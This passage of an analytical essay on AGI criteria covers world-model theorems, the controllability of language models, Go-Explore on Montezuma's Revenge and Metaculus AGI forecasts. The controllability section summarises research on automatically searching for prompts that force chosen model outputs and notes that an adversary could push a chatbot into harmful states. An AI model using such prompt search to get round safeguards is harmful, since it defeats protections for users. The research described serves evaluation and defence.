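Reaching a single goal can also require a lot of knowledge if it takes many steps. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that an optimal policy for one goal contains $n \log m$ bits of information, where $n$ is the number of states and $m$ the number of actions, for an observer who initially knows nothing about the environment. With seven states and four buttons, that is 14 bits, and the lock's code contains 12 bits.

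### Knowing without being able

The goals in the proof demand almost no skill. Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the goals have no time limit, so an agent can attain them by choosing its first action well and then moving at random. On the lock, such an agent would answer all 18 questions correctly. But if asked to open the lock in six presses, it would succeed only about once in 1,024 trials, because its last five presses would be random.

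Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a small set of simple tasks could give an agent enough knowledge to generalize, in principle, to any task. In practice, the agent may still fail to work out how to use that knowledge. Most people can't solve a Rubik's Cube, for example, even if they have handled one and know what every turn does.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose their actions partly by chance, provided the failure rate is below one half. The method fails at one half because an agent that knows nothing can flip a coin for its first press and still attain every either-or goal at least half as often as the best agent. Another extension covers environments that the agent sees only in part. It holds even if somebody covers the lock's display, since the goals refer to the lock's real state and an agent can attain one without finding out. Cifuentes calls this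 somewhat counterintuitive. The extension would not hold if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and it might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

A separate result, for agents whose choices involve no chance, requires competence at far fewer goals. The original theorem assumes competence at every goal up to a given depth, and the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Cifuentes assumes competence only at goals with two alternatives, each a single fixed sequence, such as "press C first and have B work three times running, or press D first and have it fail eight times running". The error for these goals is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tries, rather than to its square root.

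### Can an agent be that reliable?

The main published objection concerns the failure rate. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no limit below 1 on an agent's failure rate can hold for goals of every depth unless the agent is perfect, at least if its choices depend only on the goal and the current state. Small faults compound, so an agent that gets each of 500 steps right 99 percent as often as the best agent will complete all 500 only 0.7 percent as often.

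The original theorem still holds at any fixed depth, but the objection changes how to interpret the last column of the table. If faults compound in this way, an agent with a failure rate of 0.99 at depth 200,001 still gets each step right about 99.998 percent as often as the best agent, so it is unsurprising that it has an accurate model.

Lu and colleagues drop the requirement of uniform competence and test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. An agent that does well on these goals must have an accurate estimate of that transition, regardless of its estimates of the others. They tried this in a simulated maze with 625 positions. The agent consistently took near-optimal routes when they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions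 that had failed. The drawback is that the tester needs each transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions pass.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, instead requires a low failure rate only on average over the test goals. This condition is easier to check but supports a weaker conclusion. The bound on the average error never falls below the average failure rate, however long the goals are, because an agent could be right about most transitions and ignorant of a few. Nayebi also stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent distinguishes states that its goals never test. For example, an agent whose goals concern only the lock's position doesn't need to know the color of the casing.

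*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that follow instructions in ordinary language. It proves that such agents must have partial models, which cover the states and actions relevant to doing what the user wants. In the paper's tabletop robotics tasks, searching with partial models earned higher rewards than searching with full ones.

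### When the goals define the states

All these results start from a list of states and define goals in terms of them. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) argues that for people and animals, states also depend on goals. It starts with experiences, which are sequences of actions and observations, and defines a goal as a preference among probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that the agent values equally form a single "telic" state, from the Greek *telos*, meaning purpose.

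In their example, someone who only wants to get to the park can treat every route there as the same state. If she also wants coffee, the routes that pass her favorite café become a separate state, even though the streets haven't changed.

The same applies to the lock, whose buttons can be pressed in 4,096 different six-press sequences. Someone who only wants it open needs two states, one for the sequence that opens it and one for the other 4,095. Someone who cares how far the lock gets needs seven. Someone who also wants to spare a worn C button must divide those seven further by how often each sequence uses C, a distinction missing from the seven states in the first section.

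Telic-controllability is a reachability condition on such states. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024) defines it as a joint property of an agent and its telic states. The agent starts with a default policy and changes it in steps of limited size. If a finite number of steps can take it to every telic state, the condition holds. The size of a step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one,

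$$D = \sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x)\,\log_2 \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

where $x$ can stand for a sequence of presses.

Suppose the default is to press buttons at random. A policy of always entering the code differs from that default by 12 bits. An agent that can change its policy by 2 bits per step can reach it in six steps, by fixing one press at a time. But this lock's code contains a D, and an agent whose default never includes D can't reach the policy in any number of steps, because adding a press that had zero probability makes the divergence infinite. The condition therefore excludes agents whose habits are too rigid to change in small steps, which a list of the lock's reachable states would not reveal.

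The condition depends on which policies an agent could reach, whether or not it would find them, so an agent that starts by pressing at random satisfies it without knowing the code. The condition also becomes easier to meet as an agent's goals make fewer distinctions. For example, an agent that doesn't care what the lock does has only one telic state and is already in it. This would disqualify the condition as a criterion for AGI, but Amir and colleagues are trying to explain how purposeful agents come to represent the world as they do, and it makes sense that an agent with simple goals would represent the world simply.

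### From one lock to every lock

An agent that can attain any goal in one environment can't necessarily do so in another. To pass the theorem's test on the lock, an agent must know that lock's code. If somebody sets a new code at random, the old code will be right at 1.5 of the six positions on average, the same as a guess. The 49-entry table, with a few dozen more entries for the first presses, would be enough to answer all 18 either-or questions about its own lock, while the learner could answer them only after opening the lock once. If the test uses only one lock, it favors the system that can't adapt, as a count of presses does.

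Coping with change can even require a kind of knowledge that attaining every goal does not. Suppose the lock has a green light that comes on whenever the display shows 6. Either the display switches on the light, or the light's circuit drives the display. Every press has the same result in both cases, so an agent can attain every goal without knowing which is true. But if somebody disconnects the display, the light will still work only if its circuit was driving the display.

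Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than attaining new goals in an old one. They show this by comparing their theorem with an earlier one, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, about agents that adapt when their environment changes. A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition behind the earlier result. An agent that keeps achieving its goal despite disturbances must have learned what its success depends on, what those things depend on, and so on.

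The best reply is to treat all 4,096 locks as one larger environment, with the code as part of the state. An agent that attains every goal there can open any of the locks. The theorem doesn't apply yet, because no button press changes the code, so the agent can't get from a state with one code to a state with another. Adding a fifth button that sets a new code at random would fix that. The agent must also see the whole state, so the display has to show the code. A table with an entry for every pair of states could still pass, but it would have about 822 million entries, while the rule "press what the display shows" fits on one line. If the display hides the code, even the best agent has to guess after each change, so the learner's initial ignorance no longer counts against it. Either way, the test now rewards knowing how locks of this design work.

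If the environment is the whole world, the goals include opening every lock, speaking every language and running every laboratory. No narrow system could pass, but nobody else could either. The real world doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions, since some changes are permanent and no agent sees everything. Even if it did, a passing agent would need an accurate model of the whole world. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalize across a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and that where nobody can learn such a model in advance, agents will have to learn as they go.

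People don't have such a model. They understand the parts of the world they deal with, as Lu and colleagues expect of any limited agent in a world too large to explore. A criterion that requires competence at every goal in the world would therefore exclude humans. Requiring success at most goals would include them, but the goals would again have to be chosen and weighted.

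## Which outputs a language model can be made to produce

In the tests so far, an agent acts on an environment. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, instead studies what an outside controller can make a system do through its inputs. Since 2023, several groups have applied it to language models. The prompt is the control input, the text the model produces is the state, and the reachable set contains every output that some prompt produces. The user now takes the place of the agent, and the model that of the lock. *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), covers this work and the use of language models to design controllers.

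Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, define reachability for a dialogue. It begins from a context $x_0$, and at each turn the user enters an input and the model answers. A fixed rule, the readout, converts the answer into a value $y$, such as its length in characters. In one illustration, the user asks for a string of five characters. The model answers "A string", which has eight, then "Cake", which has four, and finally "Cakes". The reachable set after $t$ turns is

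$$\mathcal{R}(x_0,\mathcal{U},t) = \{\,y : \text{some inputs } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1} \text{ in } \mathcal{U} \text{ give } y_t = y\,\},$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of permitted inputs. Reachability concerns one starting context. A system is controllable on a set of values if, for some number of turns, it can reach all of them from every starting context. The lock is controllable on all seven of its states, because seven presses can take it from any state to any other.

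### Two studies of older models

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether a user could steer a language model into any "state of mind". Reachability alone is too weak a test, because a model that picks its words with enough randomness has some chance of producing any sequence of words, including gibberish. They therefore required the output to appear almost certainly, and considered only meaningful sentences, which they defined as those that could be assembled from pieces of text on the internet. They concluded that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in this sense, but their argument assumes that some input leads to each meaningful sentence, which is already close to the conclusion.

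In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) measured reachability on Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which are now old and small models. For each short excerpt from a Wikipedia article, they chose a target for the next token (a word or piece of a word). They then searched automatically for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the excerpt, would make the target the model's most likely next token.

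| Target token | Share reached | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The one that came next in the article | over 97% | all three |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest | at least 85% | all three |
| Drawn evenly from likeliest to least likely | 46% | Falcon-7b |

The first row covers 5,000 excerpts and the second covers only 25. The figures are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt works. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which allows about $10^{48}$ prompts of ten tokens. Among the targets the search reached, unlikely tokens needed prompts no longer than likely ones did. The probability a model initially gives a token is therefore a poor guide to whether a user can elicit it.

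The results for single-token outputs can't extend to all longer outputs. If a model always picks its likeliest token, each prompt has exactly one output, so the model can't produce more distinct outputs than there are prompts. Prompts of up to ten tokens can therefore reach at most about one in 65,000 of the possible eleven-token outputs, however good the model is.

### How GenCtrl estimates a reachable set

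GenCtrl is a toolkit that estimates reachable sets by sampling. The tester first divides the possible values into bins, a step called coarse-graining. "Even or odd" already has two bins, and a formality score from 0 to 1 with a tolerance of 0.1 has ten. The tester then draws random requests from a template, such as "Generate a story that is 37% formal" with varying percentages, runs a dialogue for each, and records which bins the outputs fall into.

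The guarantee covers every bin that turns up with a probability of at least $p$. The chance that $m$ dialogues all miss one such bin is at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance of missing any of $N$ bins is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, the tester needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)}$$

dialogues, and at least $N$. With ten bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, that is 104 dialogues, and with 100 bins it is 149. The derivation assumes nothing about how the model works, so it applies to any system whose outputs fall into a finite number of bins. In a trial with the model Gemma3-4B, about 40 dialogues would have been enough, so the formula is cautious but not wasteful. Looking for rarer outcomes costs far more. (An example in the appendix with $p = 0.001$ and eight bins asks for 2,204 samples. The formula gives 5,073, and the lower figure seems to come from mixing base-10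 and natural logarithms.)

The threshold $p$ changes what "reachable" means. Suppose a tester applies the method to the lock by pressing six random buttons per trial. A trial has at least a 5 percent chance of ending in only two states, 0 and 1, so the guarantee covers only those. Six correct presses always open the lock, but six random presses have a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing so, and 104 trials would miss the open state 97 percent of the time. GenCtrl's estimate thus falls between what is reachable and what a particular way of choosing inputs reaches.

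To estimate controllability, the tester repeats the reachability test from many starting contexts and keeps only the bins reached from every one. The aim is to find the values that can be reached from at least 90 percent of contexts. For ten bins, the paper's settings require roughly 60 contexts and 200 dialogues from each, or about 12,000 dialogues in total.

Keeping only the bins that every context reached is stricter than the aim. A value that 95 percent of contexts can reach belongs in the set, but the chance that 60 random contexts all reach it is only about 5 percent. The procedure can therefore leave out values that belong, although Cheng and colleagues state that it never does. One of their own examples has four starting contexts and four string lengths, and each length is reachable from exactly three of the contexts. If the requirement is 75 percent of contexts, all four lengths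 qualify. But if the remaining context for each length never produces it, the procedure leaves out all four lengths once the sample includes every context. A verdict of "not controllable" may therefore mean only that a few contexts failed.

### Even numbers, formal stories and the length of words

In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested three language models, each with three to four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A fourth model wrote the conversation openers used as starting contexts. Each dialogue had up to five turns, and after a wrong answer a script sent the model feedback on the error, for example that its story was too formal. The table gives the share of requested values on which each model was controllable when the first request included five worked examples.

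| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story with a given formality | below 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Even or odd number | below 100% | 100% | below 100% |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | below 80% | below 80% | 80% |
| Sentence with a given average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |

Only three of the twelve combinations reached 100 percent, and no model reached it on formality without the worked examples. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models are seldom controllable even on simple tasks. The models' ranking also changed from task to task. Qwen3-4B was the best at even and odd numbers but the worst at word length, where it tended to produce stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox.

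These results depend heavily on the prompts. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input produces the requested levels of formality, including the two extremes, so a low score doesn't mean that no input can produce them. They also say their guarantees don't apply to other prompts, readouts or starting contexts.

Some of the tasks are also odd. In one scripted dialogue, Qwen3-4B had to write a story that was 96.31 percent formal, and its answer scored 99.72. After being told three times that it was too formal, the model was still rewording the same instruction to proceed to a designated location, and it scored 99.64. A person would probably do no better, since a separate neural network defines the scale and nobody in the dialogue can see how it works.

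A model can also be accurate on average without being controllable. SmolLM3-3B was highly accurate overall at giving even or odd numbers on request, but it wasn't controllable because its accuracy varied with the starting context. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly* reports that the model failed this task completely, which overstates the failure.

The Decoder also points out that the study left out the frontier models that many people use. The largest model tested was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Controllability rose with size within the Qwen family, but when the prompt had no examples, the largest model's stories still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for stories with random formality. Frontier models would very likely do better on most of these tasks, but the study can't show by how much.

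The image generators that Cheng and colleagues tested had similar trouble. FLUX-s, the best at counting, was typically off by about 3.5 objects when asked for between 0 and 20. FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, produced images at every level of color saturation, from none to full, but the correlation between the requested and produced levels was below 0.1, so users had almost no control over which level they got.

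### Programs that reach everything

The saturation result suggests that a program could pass without following requests. One that always prints a random whole number will produce both even and odd numbers from every starting context, so it is fully controllable by GenCtrl's measure. Gemma3-4B fell short on the same task. Cheng and colleagues separately score the match between request and output, which they call calibration. The random program would do badly on that score because it is right only half the time.

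Requiring calibration doesn't make the test a good criterion for AGI, because a few lines of code can find the last "even" or "odd" in the request and print 2 or 3, respectively. This program is perfectly controllable and perfectly calibrated, but it can do nothing else. Each new readout would need a new program, but that shows how much the score depends on a metric chosen for one domain.

A program that repeats its input would pass a reachability test that omitted the readouts and required only that a system be able to produce every possible text. The user can get any text by typing it, whatever the starting context.

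| Program | Can a user get any text from it? | Does it give both even and odd numbers on GenCtrl's requests? | Is the number the one requested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its input | yes | no | no |
| Prints a random whole number | no | yes | half the time |
| Looks for "even" or "odd" | no | yes | always |

Bhargava and colleagues exclude the trivial solution in which the user writes the desired output. Their formalism would otherwise allow this, because the user and the model add tokens to the same text. The exclusion doesn't cover a program that does the copying itself, because the program then generates the output.

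Forbidding prompts that contain the desired output would not fix the test, because a program that prints its input backwards would get around most such bans. No rule of this kind can solve the underlying problem. To produce every text of $n$ tokens, any program with one output per prompt needs at least as many prompts as there are texts. With Falcon's vocabulary, all but about one in 65,000 of those prompts must be at least $n$ tokens long. The program that repeats its input needs prompts of exactly $n$ tokens. Even a superintelligence could hardly use much shorter prompts, so a test that demands full reachability can't distinguish it from this one-line program.

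A capable model has an advantage over a program that repeats its input, but only on some outputs. "List the first 1,000 primes" has 27 characters, and the correct answer has 3,803 digits. The user need not know most of those digits to get them from the model, but would have to type all of them into the repeating program. A tester could therefore give a system a higher score for producing more useful output from less prompting, much like the discount for modifications in the section on universal intelligence. But a program that only lists primes would do well on this request, so the tester would again have to choose a range of requests and weight them.

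### Who does the searching

Soatto and colleagues write that the human in a conversation with a chatbot "plays the role of the controller". They describe finding an input that yields a desired output as reverse-engineering the model. Cheng and colleagues study whether such an input exists among those permitted, but not how to find it.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compute any computable function given the right prompt. Because the network has a fixed size, the prompt has to contain whatever is specific to the function. The user therefore has to supply a program instead of just stating a goal, and this same difference weakened the analogy behind goal-completeness.

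In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that many common components of neural networks can almost always produce any output, given the right input. This concerns them because those outputs include harmful ones. If "almost always" has its usual mathematical sense, the exceptions are a negligible share of all possible parameter settings. The result would then also hold for nearly all untrained networks, and a property that an untrained network has can't be a sign of intelligence.

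Reachability therefore depends on both the user and the system. If a user may press only button A, the lock never leaves state 0, even though the lock itself has not changed. With all four buttons, someone who knows the code can put the lock in any state, but nobody would call the lock intelligent because of this. In the terms used in the section on empowerment, the number of outputs a user can reliably get from a model measures the user's options rather than the model's.

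None of these authors proposes full reachability as a test for general intelligence. Cheng and colleagues want developers to check whether they can steer a model before relying on that ability. Bhargava and colleagues hope to make AI systems as dependable as the machines to which engineers already apply control theory. For both purposes, it makes sense to credit the system with responding well to its controller, as we credit a car with good steering.

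Developers also don't always want a model to be more steerable. Soatto and colleagues see their result as a warning that a skilled adversary could push a chatbot into any state, and they recommend safeguards that keep it out of certain states, much as a robot's planner keeps it away from obstacles. A model that reliably refuses to write malware has a smaller reachable set than one that complies. If full reachability were the criterion, adding that safeguard would count against the model, even if it were still able to write malware.

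To find out whether a model can search for prompts itself, a tester has to put it in the user's place. Bhargava and colleagues include one way to do this in their open problems, where they ask how well one language model can learn to control another. The first model would receive the goal, choose prompts for the second, and receive its outputs. The first model's score would then be evidence of its own ability to search, since the second model would be the system it was trying to control.

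## Visiting all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge as a forecasting criterion

Another way to find out whether a system can search is to put it in a video game and count the places it gets to. Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts future events, uses such a count in a question about the arrival of general AI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single system would first meet four conditions, and about 1,700 people had made forecasts by late October 2025. An early version of the page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called a system that meets them an AGI. The system must be able to:

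- reliably seem human to the judges in a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize";
- score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, "using just images of the exam pages" and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from "just visual inputs and standard controls", and "explore all 24 rooms" after "the equivalent of less than 100 hours" of play at normal speed.

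In a Turing test, judges chat with hidden people and programs and try to tell them apart. The Loebner Prize was an annual Turing test contest, and its silver award was for a program that could pass in writing. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes some common sense to resolve, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The page describes all four conditions as easy for "a typical college-educated human". That is doubtful for the SAT, since about three quarters of test takers score below the 75th percentile.

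### Rooms as goals

The Atari condition is a reachability test. In Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 game, the player guides an explorer through a pyramid of connected rooms full of ladders, ropes, locked doors and rolling skulls. Each room is the set of states in which the explorer is inside it, and the system has to reach 24 such sets in any order. Entering a room counts as a visit even if the explorer dies immediately. This description of the game is very coarse, because the Atari 2600's 128 bytes of memory allow up to $2^{1024}$ states, or about $10^{308}$, and the condition distinguishes them only by room.

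The number of rooms visited is also a domain-specific metric. It is a sensible measure of progress in Montezuma's Revenge, but Breakout takes place on a single screen, so counting rooms would give a beginner and a champion the same score.

The criterion could mean that the system has to enter each room at some point during its 100 hours, perhaps in different games, or that it has to learn to visit all 24 in a single game. A system that played thousands of games and got into the last room only once would pass under the first reading but probably fail under the second.

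On either reading, the pyramid's layout is the same in every game, so the condition tests generality across goals in one environment, not across environments. The computer engineer Steve Wozniak proposed a test of the opposite kind, in which a robot must enter a randomly chosen American home, make coffee with whatever machine is there, and serve it. The goal is always the same, but the kitchen is new each time, so the robot can't rely on a stored route.

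### Why the game was hard to learn

Most programs that learned to play Atari games used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that raised its score. This works well when points come often. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first points come from a key, which the explorer reaches by climbing down a ladder, jumping to a rope, crossing the floor past a skull and climbing up again on the far side. The explorer loses a life by falling or touching the skull. A program that moves at random almost never reaches the key, so its score stays at zero and it has nothing to learn from. DQN, the DeepMind program that in 2015 learned dozens of Atari games from the screen, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

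The lock becomes a similar problem if somebody covers the display and the only signal is the lock opening. At one press per frame of the game, blind search has a 62 percent chance of opening a lock with a twelve-press code within 100 hours. The chance falls to 6 percent for a fourteen-press code and about 1 in 68,000 for a twenty-press code.

Some programs gave themselves extra reward for reaching places they had not seen before. This helped, but a program could use up the reward near a doorway, move off in another direction, and then have no reason to go back. Even a program that tried to go back would usually add random moves to keep exploring, and in this game one random move at the edge of a platform can be fatal.

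### Remember, return, explore

Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues built a program that separates returning from exploring. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes a first phase that keeps an archive of "cells", each of which is a group of similar game states, along with a route to each cell. The archive starts with only the opening position. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive.
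2. Return to it by the stored route, without any random moves.
3. Explore from there with random moves.
4. Add any new cell to the archive with the route that led to it, and replace the stored route to an old cell if the new one is better.

A small version of this method works on the lock. Suppose each number on the display is a cell, and the program always returns to the highest number it has reached and tries one random press. It needs four tries on average at each of the six positions. If it can reload a saved copy of the lock after a mistake, it opens the lock in 24 presses on average. If it has to press its way back from state 0, it needs 69. Pressing at random without an archive takes 5,460 presses on average.

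If the program reloads saved copies but picks evenly among all the cells in its archive, the average rises from 24 presses to 84, because the program wastes most of its tries on positions it has already solved.

The definition of a cell matters even more. With the display covered, all seven states look alike and form a single cell, so the archive never grows and a program that explores one press at a time never gets past state 1.

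For Atari games, the general version of Go-Explore makes its cells by shrinking the screen image until small differences vanish, which requires no knowledge of the game. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on the same method, reports that the exploration phase found routes with superhuman scores in all 55 Atari games it covered. In 46 of them, these routes scored higher than the best existing algorithms.

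The programmers could also specify which information Go-Explore used. For Montezuma's Revenge, they defined a cell by the explorer's room and coordinates, the level, and the keys. With these cells, the program reached the end of the third level, which is the paper's standard for completely solving the game. The coordinates also let it favor cells whose neighbors it hadn't visited, which greatly improved its results in Montezuma's Revenge but made little difference in Pitfall, another hard Atari game. Relying on the layout of one pyramid is a fair sign that a system is narrow, even though Go-Explore's four steps are general.

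Exploration produces only a fixed route, so Go-Explore's second phase trains a policy that can cope with small disturbances. One way is to start the policy near the end of a good route, train it until it does as well as the route did, and then move the starting point back a little at a time. The finished policy plays from the beginning and doesn't need the archive.

Both phases can use the emulator, the software that imitates the console. An emulator can save the game's exact state and reload it instantly, so the program can return to a cell without playing its way back. Without this, a program has to either replay its moves, which works only if the game responds in exactly the same way each time, or learn a goal-conditioned policy that can get back to a given cell. Reloading a saved game isn't among the Atari's standard controls, so a strict judge might reject a system that had learned this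 way. A judge could also reject the version with hand-picked cells because it had more information than what was on the screen.

### What 100 hours allows

The Atari shows 60 frames a second, so 100 hours of play is $100 \times 3{,}600 \times 60 = 21.6$ million frames. The table compares this with some other amounts.

| Frames | Length of play | Multiple of the 100-hour budget |
|---|---|---|
| 108,000 | 30 minutes | 0.005 |
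| 21.6 million | 100 hours | 1 |
| 200 million | 39 days | 9 |
| 1 billion | 193 days | 46 |
| 10 billion | 5.3 years | 463 |

Training runs on Atari games were commonly 200 million frames long, and researchers often used a billion or more for the hardest games. Go-Explore's first phase, titled "Explore until solved" in the 2019 paper, has no fixed length. A billion-frame run would use 46 times the 100-hour budget, even if the second phase took no frames. A narrow system of this kind passes the test if there is no budget but fails if it has to finish within 100 hours.

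Whether a program passes also depends on which frames count. Suppose a room takes a minute (3,600 frames) to reach from the start, and the program explores for 400 frames each time it gets there. If it can reload a saved game at the room, 21.6 million frames allow 54,000 attempts. If it must play its way back, each attempt takes 4,000 frames, which allows only 5,400. The phrase "equivalent of" real-time play presumably permits a sped-up emulator, but it leaves unclear whether the minute skipped by reloading should count toward the limit.

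A budget of 21.6 million frames sets a minimum learning speed, which has little to do with how broad a system's abilities are. A system with a better exploration method might stay within the budget and still play only this game. A programmer could even store a complete list of joystick moves, which the system could replay to visit the rooms without any practice. Only the requirement that the system "learn" the game rules out such a list.

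Another Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), set a much shorter limit of 30 minutes. That is 108,000 frames, a 200th of what the general-AI question allows. In a snapshot of the 30-minute question, the median forecast of 61 people was 29 January 2026. A system that learned that fast would need to start with most of its knowledge, such as what ladders and keys are for.

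### Four tasks for one system

The question's main protection against narrow systems is the requirement that a single system have all four abilities. Go-Explore can't read an exam paper or hold a conversation. Metaculus explains "unified" to mean that the system should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question, or report its progress and name the objects it sees while it plays. This is meant to exclude a program that is "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above".

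This excludes the crudest way of passing, a program that routes each input to one of four specialist systems. It also answers the suggestion in the blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* that GPT-3 and Agent57 resolved the question "in spirit" in 2020. GPT-3 was a language model and Agent57 was a program for playing Atari games. Each was broad for its time, but neither could do the other's work, and the question requires a single system that does both.

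The clause is harder to apply to a language model that writes and runs code. Such a model might write its own version of Go-Explore, train it on the game, and describe the result in fluent English. This could count as two systems, because the language model doesn't play the game itself, or as one system that built the tool it needed, as a person might. Burnell and colleagues' preference for judging whole systems supports the second reading. The frames used in training would count toward the 100 hours either way.

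Four tasks are also a small sample. A developer who wanted to pass could train one network on exactly these four and add enough commentary to satisfy the judges. Commenters on forecasting forums raised this problem about combined tests in general, arguing that the more official a list of tasks becomes, the more developers gain by training for those tasks. The requirement is useful because it is harder to pass with a narrow system than any single task would be, but passing can't establish competence at tasks outside the list.

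Other commenters objected that the forecast predicts when a system will meet these particular criteria, not when weak AGI will arrive, and that people had confused the two before. One warned that the four tasks were already almost solved and that solving them would not be enough to automate all human work. Another partly blamed readers but thought Metaculus should make its headlines match its criteria. The title's change from "Artificial General Intelligence" to "weakly general AI" partly does this.

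Requiring a system to pass every test proposed for AGI may also be too strict. Most adults would fail at least one, so the criterion may exclude the only general intelligence we know of. For this question, the SAT is the likely obstacle, because many people who could find their way around the pyramid in 100 hours would score below the 75th percentile in mathematics.

### Barnett's replacement for the game

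Matthew Barnett, a forecaster and AI researcher, later wrote a Metaculus question about the first "general AI system", without the word "weakly". It still requires one system to complete four tasks, but all four differ from those in the earlier question.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turing test of the Loebner silver type | two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
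| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas | 90% on average, and at least 75% on every task, in a large question-and-answer dataset |
| Problem solving | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt |
| Acting in an environment | 24 rooms of one video game in 100 hours | assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 |
| Who should be able to do it | a typical college-educated person | at least some people |

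In an adversarial Turing test, the judges know what to look for and try to expose the machine. The minimum of 75 percent on every task also guards against narrowness, because a system can't make up for a low score in law with a high score in physics.

Assembling the car is still a reachability test, with a finished model as the goal state, but mistakes in the physical world can be permanent. A robot that glues the wheels on in the wrong place can't start again as the explorer in the game can, so random trial and error won't work however long the robot has. The robot gets human-readable instructions, which make the goal explicit. A machine built to assemble only this car could complete the task, but the criterion requires "general robotic capabilities", of which assembling the car is an example. A judge would therefore have to decide whether a robot had those capabilities or had only practiced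 assembling model Ferraris.

Barnett later called this version out of date and wrote a third question, which drops the car and the other tasks. It requires only a Turing test of at least two hours, with judges and human participants who are experts in AI and its weaknesses. The system passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. The third question has no environment or goal state, on the assumption that experts will find any serious gap in two hours of conversation. They may find gaps in knowledge and reasoning that way, but the conversation would not reveal much about whether a system can navigate the pyramid in Montezuma's Revenge.

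### The forecast date

Metaculus forecasts for AGI have moved a long way in both directions. According to a commenter on a discussion forum, one of them went from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021 and then came down again. More recent snapshots of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) mostly show a drift toward later dates. The forecast was 18 October 2025 when the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened. A later snapshot gives 19 April 2027, and by late October 2025 the median was 17 October 2027. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus' list of AGI questions showed 23 August 2028. An undated snapshot, with more comments than the page had in October 2025, gives 3 September 2027, with a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026 and a quarter after 1 November 2029.

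Forecasters on the same website give later dates for Barnett's harder criteria. Their median date for the first general AI system was June 2033 in late October 2025, September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, and October 2032 in July 2026. The undated snapshot shows 8 November 2030. The gap between the two questions was more than five years in October 2025 and about four in July 2026, so any "Metaculus date for AGI" depends considerably on the choice of tasks.

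The question resolves only when all four conditions are met, so the last one determines the date. Blockchain News reported in February 2026 that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, considered every condition met except Montezuma's Revenge. On the play-money market, the probability of success by the end of 2025 was at one point 29 percent, and one trader bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

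If Mollick is right, the forecast now depends mostly on one old video game, including whether anyone runs a leading model on it. Companies have little commercial reason to do so, so a year's delay may reflect a lack of interest rather than a lack of ability.

His count is open to challenge, though, because the SAT condition permits fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Most leading language models have very likely seen more than that, since developers train them on enormous amounts of internet text, where old exams and practice papers are easy to find. The models do well enough on the mathematics, but a judge who applied the wording strictly could refuse to count the result.

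The question can resolve when somebody demonstrates a system that meets the conditions, or when the system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it would. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts whom he chooses in good faith decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day somebody first publicly described the system and its abilities, so a ruling in 2028 could place the arrival of weakly general AI in 2026. The play-money market depended on agreement among industry experts, and a trader complained that such experts are biased. Metaculus's panel of three is at least small enough to reach a decision, although the question's author picks the other two members.

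### General models and the game

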